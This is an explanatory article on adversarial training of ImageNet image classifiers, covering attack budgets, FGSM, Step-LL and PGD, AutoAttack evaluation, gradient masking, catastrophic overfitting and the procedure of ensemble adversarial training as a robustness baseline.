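# Ensemble adversarial training and other adversarially trained ImageNet networks as baselines for robustness claims

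## Adversarial examples, attack budgets and what a baseline is for

Adversarial training teaches an image classifier to withstand pictures altered to fool it. The network trains on altered pictures with their correct labels until it classifies most of them correctly. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) proposed a variant that takes many of the altered pictures from other networks, whose weights stay fixed. They and several other groups have adversarially trained networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and researchers now use these networks as baselines. A new defence has to beat them under the same attack before its claim to robustness is very convincing.

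*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines an adversarial example as an input designed to make a model err, although to a human it still resembles a valid input. In the best-known case, a network correctly labels a photograph as a panda, then labels it a gibbon with high confidence after a change too faint for a person to notice. Random noise rarely has this effect, even when it is much larger than the adversarial change, so the direction of the change matters more than its size.

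### What the attacker may do, and what the attacker knows

It is hard to test whether two images look alike to a person, so researchers measure the distance between them instead. An altered image $x'$ counts as adversarial if the network misclassifies it and it lies within a distance $\varepsilon$, the attacker's budget, of the original image $x$. Most of the ImageNet work uses the $\ell_\infty$ ("l-infinity") norm, which measures distance as the largest change to any single pixel value. The attacker may change every pixel at once (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, 2019), but none by more than $\varepsilon$. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 4/255 lets each value rise or fall by up to four levels.

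Real attackers face no such rule, as Carlini and colleagues admit. They justify it by arguing that a network that fails under this rule will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones, and that a precise rule makes it possible to refute claims about a defence by experiment.

A full threat model also includes what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the network's weights and can compute its gradients, which measure how the network's error responds to a small change in each pixel. A transfer attacker lacks the weights, so computes adversarial examples on another network and tries them on the target. This often works, even when the two networks have different architectures and training data. A query attacker submits pictures to the target, reads the confidence scores (or only the winning label) and adjusts the pictures in response. Such an attack can easily take more than 100,000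 queries. Papers tend to call both transfer and query attacks "black-box".

A white-box attacker can do everything that a transfer or query attacker can, so white-box attacks should succeed at least as often. When they succeed less often, the usual explanation is gradient masking, in which the network's gradients no longer point to adversarial examples even though these still exist. Tramèr and colleagues regard white-box security as the stronger property and the ideal, but they aim ensemble adversarial training at black-box security, which they call a "more tractable goal" for deployed systems.

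### Adversarial training as a minimum over a maximum

Most later work starts from a formula that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) put forward in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $x$ for an image from the data $\mathcal{D}$, $y$ for its correct label, $\delta$ for the attacker's change to the image and $L$ for the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the change within the budget that makes the loss largest for each image. Training, the outer minimum, chooses the weights that minimize the average of these worst-case losses over all images.

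Nobody can solve the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so everything depends on which attack stands in for it. The cheapest is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x_{\text{FGSM}} = x + \varepsilon\cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows, for each pixel, whether raising or lowering its value would increase the loss. FGSM keeps only the sign and moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction that increases the loss. This would be the best possible attack if the loss were a linear function of the pixels, and all of FGSM's problems arise because the loss is nonlinear.

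Step-LL, short for single-step least-likely class, works the other way round. It takes the class $y_{LL}$ that the network considers least likely for the image and steps towards it:

$$x_{\text{LL}} = x - \varepsilon\cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y_{LL})\big)$$

The sign is negative because the attacker now wants to lower the loss that the network would incur if $y_{LL}$ were the right answer. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) preferred Step-LL for training on ImageNet. Its formula doesn't use the true label, so the perturbation cannot reveal that label to the network, as they had found could happen with FGSM.

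FGSM and Step-LL each use a single gradient computation. Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses many:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x,\varepsilon}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

Each step moves the pixels by a small amount $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient at the new point. The projection $\Pi_{x,\varepsilon}$ then pulls back any pixel that has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value. The search usually begins at a random point inside the budget rather than at the image itself.

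The extra steps make the attack much stronger. When Kurakin and colleagues attacked an undefended ImageNet network, FGSM produced error rates of 63 to 69% for budgets between 2 and 32 pixel levels, while an iterated version of Step-LL fooled the network in more than 99% of cases.

Mądry and colleagues conjectured that PGD is about as strong as any attack that relies on gradients alone. They started it from 100,000 random points around the same image and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is decent evidence, but it comes from MNIST and CIFAR-10, two datasets of small images with ten classes each.

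### Why ImageNet makes this expensive

The standard ImageNet task has 1,000 classes and about 1.2 million training images, and researchers usually test on a separate set of 50,000. Each gradient step of an attack requires one forward and one backward pass through the network, roughly the same computation as an ordinary training update on the same image.

Kurakin and colleagues trained an Inception v3 network on 50 machines, with 32 images per machine at each update, for around 150,000 updates. The network therefore processed some 240 million images, counting repeats, and for nearly the whole run half of them were adversarial. Single-step examples increase the computation for such a run by about half. A 20-step attack, the length given by their rule for a budget of 16 levels, would bring it to roughly ten times that of ordinary training.

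They also tried training on multi-step examples, but this gave no robustness and markedly reduced accuracy on unaltered images. They suspected that much larger networks might be necessary. Two years later, *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018), which proposed a rival defence, still described its own adversarial training on ImageNet as "at unprecedented scale". The early ImageNet networks therefore learned from single-step attacks largely because those required little enough computation to be practical.

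### Targeted and untargeted attacks

Attackers also differ in what they count as success. An untargeted attack succeeds when the classifier $C$ gives any wrong answer, which *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) writes as $C(x') \neq y$. A targeted attack succeeds only when the classifier outputs a class $y^*$ that the attacker chose beforehand, written $C(x') = y^*$.

With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, a targeted attack is much harder than an untargeted one. The classes include many dog breeds, and an untargeted attack succeeds if the network mistakes one terrier breed for another. A targeted attack with a random target may have to make the network label the terrier a teapot. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) argue in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* that an attack that can produce chosen labels is therefore stronger than one that can only cause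 errors, but that surviving only targeted attacks is weaker evidence for a defence than surviving untargeted ones, because the defence may still fail against the easier attack.

Step-LL aims at a particular class, but Tramèr and colleagues count any misclassification of the images it produces as a success. Whether a result is "targeted" in the sense that weakens a claim therefore depends on how the experimenters scored it, not on the attack's name.

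### Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy, as Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) define it in *RobustBench*, is the share that it classifies correctly under every change within the budget. Computing robust accuracy exactly is impractical because it is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so researchers instead run an attack and count the images that the network still classifies correctly.

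An attack that succeeds on an image proves that the network is not robust there, but if it fails, a better attack may still succeed. Counting the images that withstand an attack can therefore overestimate robustness but never underestimate it, and a poor attack makes any defence look good. Methods that prove robustness mathematically give a lower bound, but it is often far below the true value, especially for networks that were not trained to make the proof easier.

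Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, aimed to tighten the upper bound without relying on the tester's skill. They traced some of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and others to its usual loss, cross-entropy, whose gradient vanishes when the network is very confident. A defender can cause this, even by accident, by multiplying the network's output scores by a large constant, which doesn't change its decisions.

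Their remedy, AutoAttack, combines four attacks with fixed settings:

- APGD-CE is PGD on the cross-entropy loss with an automatic step size. It starts with steps of twice the budget and halves them when progress stalls, restarting from the best point so far.
- Targeted APGD-DLR uses the same search with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio, and tries nine target classes in turn.
- Targeted FAB looks for the smallest change that crosses into another class, again for nine targets, instead of the greatest loss within the budget.
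- Square Attack is a query attack. It uses random search and no gradients, with 5,000 queries per image, and so gives some protection against gradient masking.

In its basic form the difference of logits ratio is

$$\text{DLR} = \frac{s_{\text{wrong}} - s_{\text{true}}}{s_{\text{first}} - s_{\text{third}}}$$

where $s_{\text{true}}$ is the network's raw score for the correct class, $s_{\text{wrong}}$ is the best score among all the other classes, and $s_{\text{first}}$ and $s_{\text{third}}$ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. Multiplying all scores by a constant multiplies the top and the bottom of the fraction alike, so the trick that blinds cross-entropy has no effect.

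AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of its four attacks breaks it. On the one ImageNet network that Croce and Hein tested at a budget of 4/255, some of the attacks broke far more images than others. The network had a clean accuracy of 63.4% and a reported robust accuracy of 33.38% in its original evaluation.

| Attack | Robust accuracy that remains |
|---|---|
| Square Attack | 46.8% |
| APGD-CE | 31.0% |
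| Targeted FAB | 28.4% |
| Targeted APGD-DLR | 27.7% |
| All four, worst case per image | 27.6% |

The 33.38% and 27.6% figures are for the same network. They differ because the second attack was stronger, and possibly because Croce and Hein used a sample of 1,000 validation images. Across 49 defended networks, most of them for smaller images, AutoAttack found lower accuracy than the original paper reported in all but one case, and the drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13 of them.

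AutoAttack is intended as a minimum test, and the 27.6% is still an upper bound. Carlini and colleagues also insist on adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence under test, because every off-the-shelf attack was developed against older defences.

### Budgets of 16/255 and 4/255 do not compare

The early ImageNet papers gave attackers a much larger budget than current benchmarks do. Kurakin and colleagues used budgets of up to 16 pixel levels (16/255), and Tramèr and colleagues wrote theirs as 16/256, a negligible difference in notation. Croce and colleagues set the ImageNet budget of their leaderboard at 4/255, a quarter of the size.

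It is easy to go wrong here. *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, whose method trains a network to give similar outputs for the clean and the altered version of a picture, claimed an accuracy of 27.9% on ImageNet. That looks like a match for the 27.6% in the table above. But the 27.9% refers to targeted attacks at 16/255 and the 27.6% to AutoAttack at 4/255, where any error counts. When Engstrom and colleagues ran PGD for up to 1,000 steps on the published version of the logit-pairing network, still with targets and still at 16/255, accuracy fell to 0.6%. (The defence's authors replied that their original figure came from other networks, which they had not released.)

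An attack budget of 16/255 permits every change that 4/255 does, so if a network's accuracy is at most 27.6% under the smaller budget, it is also at most 27.6% under the larger one. However, a network's low accuracy at 16/255 does not determine its accuracy at 4/255.

### What a baseline does

If measured robustness can only overestimate true robustness, a new defence's own figure is weak evidence by itself. A baseline is the best existing method that has already survived serious attempts to break it, and comparing the two shows whether the new idea adds anything.

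When Croce and Hein tested CIFAR-10 defences with AutoAttack, the accuracy of the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues fell from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%, a small drop after years of attacks. A later defence had seemed much better, with a reported 66.9%, but it fell to 26.93%. Testing both networks with the same strong attack would have shown that the later defence was much weaker.

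A baseline is useful for comparison only if its figure is up to date. Carlini and colleagues write that if a defence claimed 99% accuracy and a later attack reduced that to 80%, new papers should report 80%, since the original result is wrong. The two evaluations must also use the same attack budget, attacker knowledge and criterion of success, and preferably the same training data. Croce and colleagues flag entries that used extra data because it gives a clear advantage in both clean and robust accuracy.

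An undefended network is a useful second baseline because it shows how much accuracy the defence loses on ordinary pictures. *VanillaBench* (2026) supplies figures for undefended networks, which are missing from RobustBench because it ranks only robust models. *VanillaBench* calls RobustBench the most widely used benchmark of adversarial robustness.

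## Theory and loss measurements: why single-step adversarial training misleads

Before 2016, researchers had tried adversarial training only on small datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10. Kurakin and colleagues wanted to know whether it would work on ImageNet, and at first sight it worked very well. They trained Inception v3 on a mix of clean and Step-LL images to minimize

$$\frac{1}{(m-k)+\lambda k}\left(\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{clean}} L_i+\lambda\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{altered}} L_i\right)$$

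where $L_i$ is the loss on image $i$, $m=32$ is the batch size, $k=16$ is the number of altered images and $\lambda=0.3$ is the weight of an altered image relative to a clean one. With these settings the altered images make up half of the batch but carry only 23% of the weight.

They drew each altered image's budget at random between 0 and 16 pixel levels. When they kept the budget fixed, the network became robust only to changes of that size, an early hint that it was learning the attack more than the task.

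The table gives top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the network's highest-scoring class is the correct one.

| Test images | Standard training | Step-LL training |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| Step-LL, 2 levels | 30.8% | 73.5% |
| Step-LL, 8 levels | 27.2% | 74.5% |
| Step-LL, 16 levels | 29.5% | 73.9% |
| Iterated Step-LL, 2 levels | 23.3% | 29.1% |
| Iterated Step-LL, 16 levels | 0.7% | 1.5% |

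Single-step adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by less than a percentage point. It raised accuracy under Step-LL from about 30% to about 74%, but barely improved accuracy under the iterated attack.

The Step-LL figures look suspicious even without the last two rows. True robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget, but the measured accuracy rises from 73.5% at 2 levels to 74.5% at 8. The difference is small, but if accuracy barely moves when the budget grows so much, the attack probably isn't finding the worst changes.

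### Label leaking

Kurakin and colleagues stopped using FGSM for training because a network they trained on FGSM examples was more accurate on attacked images than on unaltered ones. It correctly classified 88.7% of images that FGSM had altered by 8 levels, but only 76.6% of unaltered images.

FGSM uses the correct label to compute how it alters an image, and the alteration is simple and predictable enough for a network to learn which pattern goes with which label. Kurakin and colleagues call this label leaking. They count a label as leaked if the network correctly classifies an image altered using the true label but misclassifies the same image when it is altered without that label. The effect disappeared with Step-LL, where accuracy was lower on altered images (72.0 to 73.4%) than on clean ones (77.3%). It also disappeared with iterated attacks, presumably because their alterations are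 more varied.

They then went back to an older adversarially trained MNIST classifier and found that it also leaked labels on 79 of 10,000 test images. Nobody had noticed because the attack caused far more errors than the leak prevented.

Withholding the true label only partly solves the problem. Tramèr and colleagues trained an MNIST network on FGSM examples computed from the network's own predicted labels. When they raised the perturbation budget until the attack pattern replaced the entire image, the network still classified 43% of the images correctly. The pattern often traced the digit's outline. Training had changed the network's gradients so that following them no longer produced a difficult image.

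### An untested inference about transfer attacks

Kurakin and colleagues credited their network with "indirect robustness" against attackers without access to its weights, even though it failed against iterated attacks. Iterated examples transferred poorly between networks. Single-step examples transferred much better, but the network had been trained to resist them, so these attackers seemed to have no good option.

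The argument has a gap because all four networks in their transfer experiment were undefended. The adversarially trained network had resisted single-step examples computed on itself, but nobody had yet tested it on examples transferred from other networks. When Tramèr and colleagues did so, single-step examples from other networks fooled it more often than its own.

This is the usual sign of gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues explained it by going back to what single-step adversarial training minimizes.

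### Two ways to make the training loss small

Single-step training replaces the inner maximum in Mądry and colleagues' formula with the loss after one gradient step:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[L(\theta,\,x_{\text{FGSM}},\,y)\big]$$

For a sufficiently flexible network, this objective has at least two very different kinds of minimum. At a robust minimum, no change within the budget causes a high loss, so the single step doesn't either:

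$$L(\theta, x_{\text{FGSM}}, y)\;\approx\;\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\;\approx\;0$$

At a degenerate minimum, changes that cause a high loss still exist, but the single step misses them:

$$L(\theta, x_{\text{FGSM}}, y)\;\ll\;\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

The training loss is the same in both cases. The degenerate minimum is possible because $x_{\text{FGSM}}$ depends on the weights $\theta$. Each weight update changes both how the network classifies the altered image and which altered image the attack produces next. Training can lower the loss through either effect, and nothing in the formula favours the first, which is the intended one.

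An example with a single pixel makes the failure concrete. Suppose that the attacker can change the pixel by any amount $d$ between $-1$ and $1$, and that the loss is

$$L(d)=1-0.2d+d^3$$

The slope is $-0.2+3d^2$, which equals $-0.2$ at the unaltered image ($d=0$), so a small increase in $d$ lowers the loss. FGSM therefore moves the full budget in the other direction, to $d=-1$, where the loss is $1+0.2-1=0.2$. This is only 11% of the maximum loss, which is 1.8 at $d=+1$. It is also below the original image's loss of 1.0, so the attack has made the image easier to classify. A training run that records only the loss of 0.2 will look successful.

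Taking many small steps from $d=0$ doesn't help much here. The attack stops near $d=-0.26$, where the loss has a low local peak of 1.03. It climbs to $d=+1$ only if it starts above about $+0.26$, which is one reason testers restart PGD from several random points.

### Measuring how far the single step falls short

To test whether the real network is at such a minimum, Tramèr and colleagues compared the loss after Step-LL on 1,000 test images with the highest loss that any change within the budget could cause. They used the loss that an iterated attack reached as a lower bound for that highest loss.

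They report that Step-LL came "within 19%" of the optimum on the standard Inception v3 and within 7% on the adversarially trained one. Read literally, this would make the attack better on the trained network. But elsewhere in the paper they call the same figures approximation ratios and treat an increase as an improvement, so the numbers must be shares of the optimum. Step-LL reached about a fifth of the achievable loss on the standard network and about a fourteenth on the trained one. The true ratios may be lower still, since the real optimum can exceed what the iterated attack found. (When they took some of the training examples from fixed networks, the ratio recovered to 13% for one network and 18% for another.)

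They also compared the directions of the single-step and multi-step changes using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. It fell from 0.13 on the standard network to 0.02 on the trained one. An Inception v3 input has about 268,000 pixel values, and two random directions in that many dimensions would typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.002. The single step on the trained network was therefore still slightly better aligned than chance, though much worse than on the standard network.

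Meanwhile, the average size of the gradient grew from 0.10 to 0.17. Some other defences mask their gradients by making them vanish or become numerically unstable, which a tester can spot fairly easily. Here the masking was harder to detect because the gradients were larger than before but pointed in the wrong direction.

Plots of the loss on MNIST suggest how this happens. The loss rises sharply along the network's own gradient very close to the image, then hardly changes over the rest of the budget. A step of the same size along another network's gradient reached a misclassified image. The gradient is correct at the point where the attack computes it, but it gives almost no information about the loss at the edge of the budget.

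A further test searched 500 correctly classified images for up to 100 mutually perpendicular adversarial changes aligned with the gradient. With a budget of 10 or 16 levels, the search found none for about 80% of images on the adversarially trained network, and 90 or more for most of the rest. Given the other measurements, the 80% figure is more likely a product of gradient masking than a sign of robustness, because the search works only if the gradient is a reliable guide.

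### A random first step

If the misleading part of the loss lies close to the image, an attacker can move away before computing the gradient. This is the idea behind R+Step-LL, which Tramèr and colleagues define as

$$x'=x+\alpha\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big)$$

$$x_{\text{R+LL}}=x'-(\varepsilon-\alpha)\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{x'}L(\theta,x',y_{LL})\big)$$

The first line moves every pixel up or down by $\alpha$ at random, using only the sign of the Gaussian noise $\mathcal{N}(0,I)$. The second takes an ordinary Step-LL step from the new point with the rest of the budget. On ImageNet, $\alpha$ is half the budget. The attack still needs only one gradient computation.

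In the one-pixel example, a random first step of $+0.5$ takes the attacker to a point where the slope is $+0.55$, so the remaining half of the budget takes it to $+1$, where the loss is at its maximum of 1.8. After a first step of $-0.5$ the slope is also $+0.55$, but the second step only returns the attacker to 0, where the loss is 1.0. The attack with a random first step therefore finds the maximum half the time, and otherwise still reaches a higher loss than the 0.2 from the plain single step.

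The effect on real networks was large. The table shows top-1 error rates on 10,000 test images at a budget of 16/256. It also includes error rates for a version of Step-LL that takes two gradient steps.

| Network | Step-LL | R+Step-LL | Two-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, standard | 69.6% | 80.0% | 86.3% |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained | 26.6% | 64.8% | 58.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2, standard | 50.7% | 56.3% | 69.9% |
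| Inception ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 21.4% | 37.5% | 41.6% |

Adding a random step before FGSM more than doubled the error rate of the adversarially trained Inception v3. Smaller FGSM steps cannot explain the increase, because FGSM with a reduced budget and no random step was weaker on every network tested.

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that this network's local gradients are worse than random directions for finding adversarial examples, because a random step followed by a gradient step beat two gradient steps (second row). The claim holds for this network but not for the adversarially trained Inception ResNet v2, on which the two-step attack was stronger. Inception ResNet v2 also lost much less accuracy to the random step, so the severity of the masking seems to depend on the architecture.

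As a remedy, Tramèr and colleagues trained an MNIST network on the randomized attack. Its accuracy was above 90% against R+FGSM, the FGSM version of that attack, but 18.0% against 20 steps of PGD. They then used other networks to generate training examples, and for a few years most researchers believed that single-step training could not protect against PGD.

### The revival of single-step training

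*Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) found that a random start was a sound idea but that earlier versions had got the details wrong. Its version starts each pixel's perturbation at a random value between $-\varepsilon$ and $+\varepsilon$, takes one FGSM step of $1.25\varepsilon$, and clips the result back to that range.

In R+FGSM with $\alpha=\varepsilon/2$, each pixel moves by half the budget twice, so its total change is always $-\varepsilon$, 0 or $+\varepsilon$, and the network never trains on anything in between. The one-pixel example has the same limitation, since the randomized attack can only land on 0 or $+1$. A uniform random start followed by a full step of 1 can land on other values. For example, a start at $-0.6$ leads to $+0.4$.

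Wong and colleagues separated the two changes, the uniform start and the larger step, by training on MNIST with ten random seeds for each combination:

| Start | Step | Robust accuracy (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| R+FGSM start | Half budget | 34.6 ± 36.1% |
| R+FGSM start | Full budget | 26.5 ± 32.5% |
| Uniform start | Half budget | 72.9 ± 10.4% |
| Uniform start | Full budget | 86.2 ± 0.8% |

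The standard deviation of 36 points in the first row means that some runs of R+FGSM training produced fairly robust networks and others produced networks with almost no robustness. Tramèr and colleagues' 18.0% may have been partly bad luck.

Earlier single-step training had produced networks that masked their gradients, so a reader could reasonably suspect that the new ones did too. Wong and colleagues tested this on small MNIST networks, for which an exact solver can decide whether any adversarial example exists. At a budget of 0.1 (with pixels scaled from 0 to 1), the solver confirmed 96.8% of images as robust for the single-step network and 96.7% for a PGD-trained one. Masking can't affect such a proof, but the method doesn't scale to anything near the size of an ImageNet network.

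For ImageNet they had to rely on attacks to measure robustness. They trained ResNet-50, a common 50-layer network, and tested it with 50 steps of PGD from ten random starts. They compared it with "free" adversarial training, which computes the gradients for the attack and the weight update in a single backward pass and repeats each batch several times.

| Method | Budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Training time |
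|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, random start | 2/255 | 60.9% | 43.4% | 12.1 hours |
| "Free" training | 2/255 | 64.4% | 43.3% | 52.2 hours |
| FGSM, random start | 4/255 | 55.5% | 30.2% | 12.1 hours |
| "Free" training | 4/255 | 60.4% | 31.1% | 52.2 hours |

The run took 12 hours on one machine with four consumer graphics cards, whereas Kurakin and colleagues had used 50 machines. Much of the saving comes from techniques unrelated to the attack, such as lower-precision arithmetic, a learning rate that rises and then falls, and smaller images early in training. Lower precision alone would cut "free" training to 38.8 hours. The two methods have about equal robust accuracy, but the faster one's clean accuracy is 3.5 to 5 points lower.

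Wong and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they say that their method is as effective as PGD training. On CIFAR-10, their best single-step network kept 46.1% accuracy under PGD. That matches the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had reported for PGD training, but when Wong and colleagues applied the same speed-up techniques to PGD training, it reached 50.7%. They did not train a PGD network on ImageNet for comparison, but they did show that single-step training can produce real robustness there at the small budgets in the table.

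### Catastrophic overfitting

The method is also fragile. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Wong and colleagues found that starting FGSM from the unaltered image, or doubling the step to $2\varepsilon$, produced networks with about 85% clean accuracy and 0.00% accuracy under PGD. These networks had been reasonably robust earlier in training, but within a couple of epochs (passes through the training data) they lost their robustness to PGD while their accuracy on the FGSM training examples rose. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting.

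This failure can go unnoticed because all the metrics normally recorded during single-step training keep improving. Checking one batch with a five-step PGD attack after each epoch is enough to detect it. By stopping at the last good epoch, Wong and colleagues recovered 38.9% robust accuracy for the run that started from the unaltered image and 40.4% for the run with the doubled step.

They attributed the collapse to a lack of variety in the training attack. If the attack only changes pixels by certain amounts, the network learns to withstand only those amounts. As evidence, they attacked a collapsed network with PGD and found that PGD's pixel changes lay more often in the interior of the budget, where the training examples had not been. But this can't be the full explanation, because training with the uniform random start can still collapse.

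The 2025 thesis *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* looks at individual training images instead. It describes "abnormal adversarial examples", images that the attack alters to raise the loss but whose loss falls. The one-pixel example is one, since its loss drops from 1.0 to 0.2. A few of these images appear before the collapse, while the network still seems to be training normally, and the thesis proposes a penalty to keep their number from growing.

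The most detailed measurements come from Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*. Pan retrained a small network on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM and saved its weights every 100 batches. Between two successive saves, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the FGSM direction and a PGD direction fell from 0.82 to 0.00. Tramèr and colleagues had measured essentially the same cosine on finished ImageNet networks, and Pan's measurements show that the gradient can go from useful to useless within a fraction of an epoch.

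Pan also kept a running average of the weights, which stayed robust throughout, with 44 to 46% accuracy under PGD. Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed 69 to 77% of the robustness. According to Pan, the weights drift in a direction along which the training loss is nearly flat, so gradient descent does not bring them back. This fits the theory of two minima well, except that here no barrier separates them.

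Pan's remedy is to reset the weights to their running average whenever robustness on held-out images drops by more than eight points. None of four CIFAR-10 runs with this reset ended in collapse, but Pan acknowledges that this result is statistically compatible with a collapse rate as high as 53%. The reset fails for plain FGSM training, the method on which Pan made the measurements, because the running average eventually drifts too. The reset needs a training method with extra loss terms that keep the average robust.

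Two other explanations concern what the network learns. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) attributes the collapse to forgetting. After the collapse, the network relies far less on features that several classes share, as cars and trucks might share wheels. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a pattern that an attacker plants in the training data so that the network gives a particular answer whenever the pattern appears. In this comparison, the FGSM perturbation corresponds to the pattern, so catastrophic overfitting is closely related to label leaking.

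These accounts are largely compatible, since a network can drift along a flat direction, begin to recognize the attack's pattern and stop using shared features within the same few hundred batches. The loss of shared features could easily be an effect of the collapse, but abnormal examples and the decline in cosine both appear before robustness falls. In Pan's runs, the cosine fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before the drop in robustness.

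Pan found that the collapsing network's robust accuracy was 86% and rising under a three-step PGD attack, while the ten-step attack was breaking the network. Testing a defence with a few extra gradient steps is therefore not enough to rule out masking.

### How well the newer single-step methods work

Researchers have proposed many ways to prevent the collapse. *SORA* (2026) sorts them mainly into methods that add randomness to the attack, add a penalty to the loss or adapt the step size. N-FGSM, for instance, draws its starting noise from a range wider than the budget. GradAlign penalizes a network when its gradients at neighbouring points are misaligned, which directly targets the nonlinearity that makes the single step unreliable.

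Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, trained more than twenty methods with the same architecture and settings on each dataset and tested them with AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, PGD training with weight averaging reached 50.5% robust accuracy in 7,027 seconds. The closest single-step methods reached 50.0 to 50.1% in well under half the time. Pan and Yao developed one of these, LIET, with two colleagues, but methods from other groups did about as well.

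The method of Wong and colleagues reached 43.1%, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points over three seeds, which Pan and Yao read as a sign of catastrophic overfitting. N-FGSM took about the same time and reached 47.8%, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. The 2020 random-start method of Wong and colleagues is therefore no longer the best single-step method, and it is a weak choice as a paper's only single-step baseline.

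The benchmark does not include full ImageNet. Its hardest dataset is Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes and much smaller images. There LIET matched PGD training (19.9% against 19.8%) in less than half the time, but other methods scaled poorly from CIFAR-10. NuAT, which had the highest AutoAttack score of any single-step method on CIFAR-10, fell to 10.2%, and GradAlign took longer to train than PGD. A variant of the penalty on abnormal examples averaged 8.7% with a standard deviation of 11.7 points in the benchmark results that Pan reproduces, so it failed in at least some runs. A method that is stable on small images may well collapse on ImageNet, and only a test with a strong multi-step attack would reveal the collapse.

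## How ensemble adversarial training works and how it differs from standard adversarial training

In 2017 there was no known way to make single-step adversarial training reliable, so Tramèr and colleagues took adversarial examples from networks that had already been trained. This seemed simpler than two other ways they considered to avoid the degenerate minimum, at which the network weakens its own training attack. One was to use a multi-step attack, which is harder for the network to weaken but takes far more computation. The other, which Baluja and Fischer had suggested, was to train a second network to generate the adversarial examples, but that would probably need careful tuning to stop one network from overpowering the other.

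### The procedure

1. Choose two or three networks that have already finished training on ImageNet, and keep their weights fixed from then on.
2. For each batch, pick one source at random from the fixed networks and the network in training.
3. Compute Step-LL examples on that source for half of the images in the batch, and replace those images with the altered versions. The correct labels stay the same.
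4. Update the network in training on the mixed batch.

If there are $n$ sources, counting the network in training, the average loss on an altered image is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left[L(\theta,\,x+\delta_\theta,\,y)+\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}L(\theta,\,x+\delta_i,\,y)\right]$$

Here $\delta_\theta$ is the change Step-LL computes on the network being trained, and $\delta_i$ is the change it computes on the $i$-th fixed network. The first term depends on the weights $\theta$ both directly and through $\delta_\theta$, so training can still lower that term by weakening the attack. In the other terms, $\delta_i$ doesn't depend on $\theta$, so training can lower the loss only by making the network classify the altered image better.

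In the one-pixel example from the previous section, the attacker followed the network's own gradient to $d=-1$, where the loss was only 0.2. A fixed network whose loss rises with $d$ would give $d=+1$ instead, where the loss of the network in training is 1.8. The network in training can't remove this example by changing its own slope at $d=0$.

Tramèr and colleagues argue that outside examples approximate the inner maximum well, because adversarial examples transfer between networks. This is generous, since Step-LL examples from other networks fooled the standard Inception v3 on at most 44% of images, compared with 70% for examples computed on Inception v3 itself. Even its own examples reached only about a fifth of the achievable loss. Outside examples are harder for a network to evade than its own, but they are still far from the worst case.

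### Source and holdout networks

Tramèr and colleagues trained three ImageNet networks this way. The suffixes in the first column are their own.

| Trained network | Fixed source networks | Sources, counting itself |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 (adv-ens3) | Inception v3, ResNet v2 with 50 layers | 3 |
| Inception v3 (adv-ens4) | Inception v3, ResNet v2 with 50 layers, Inception ResNet v2 | 4 |
| Inception ResNet v2 (adv-ens) | Inception v3, Inception ResNet v2 | 3 |

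Each trained network has a fixed source model with the same architecture but different weights. The source model was trained earlier in the ordinary way.

The suffix "ens3" can confuse readers because the paper uses it in two ways. On ImageNet it means two fixed networks plus the one being trained, while in the MNIST experiments it means three fixed networks plus the one being trained.

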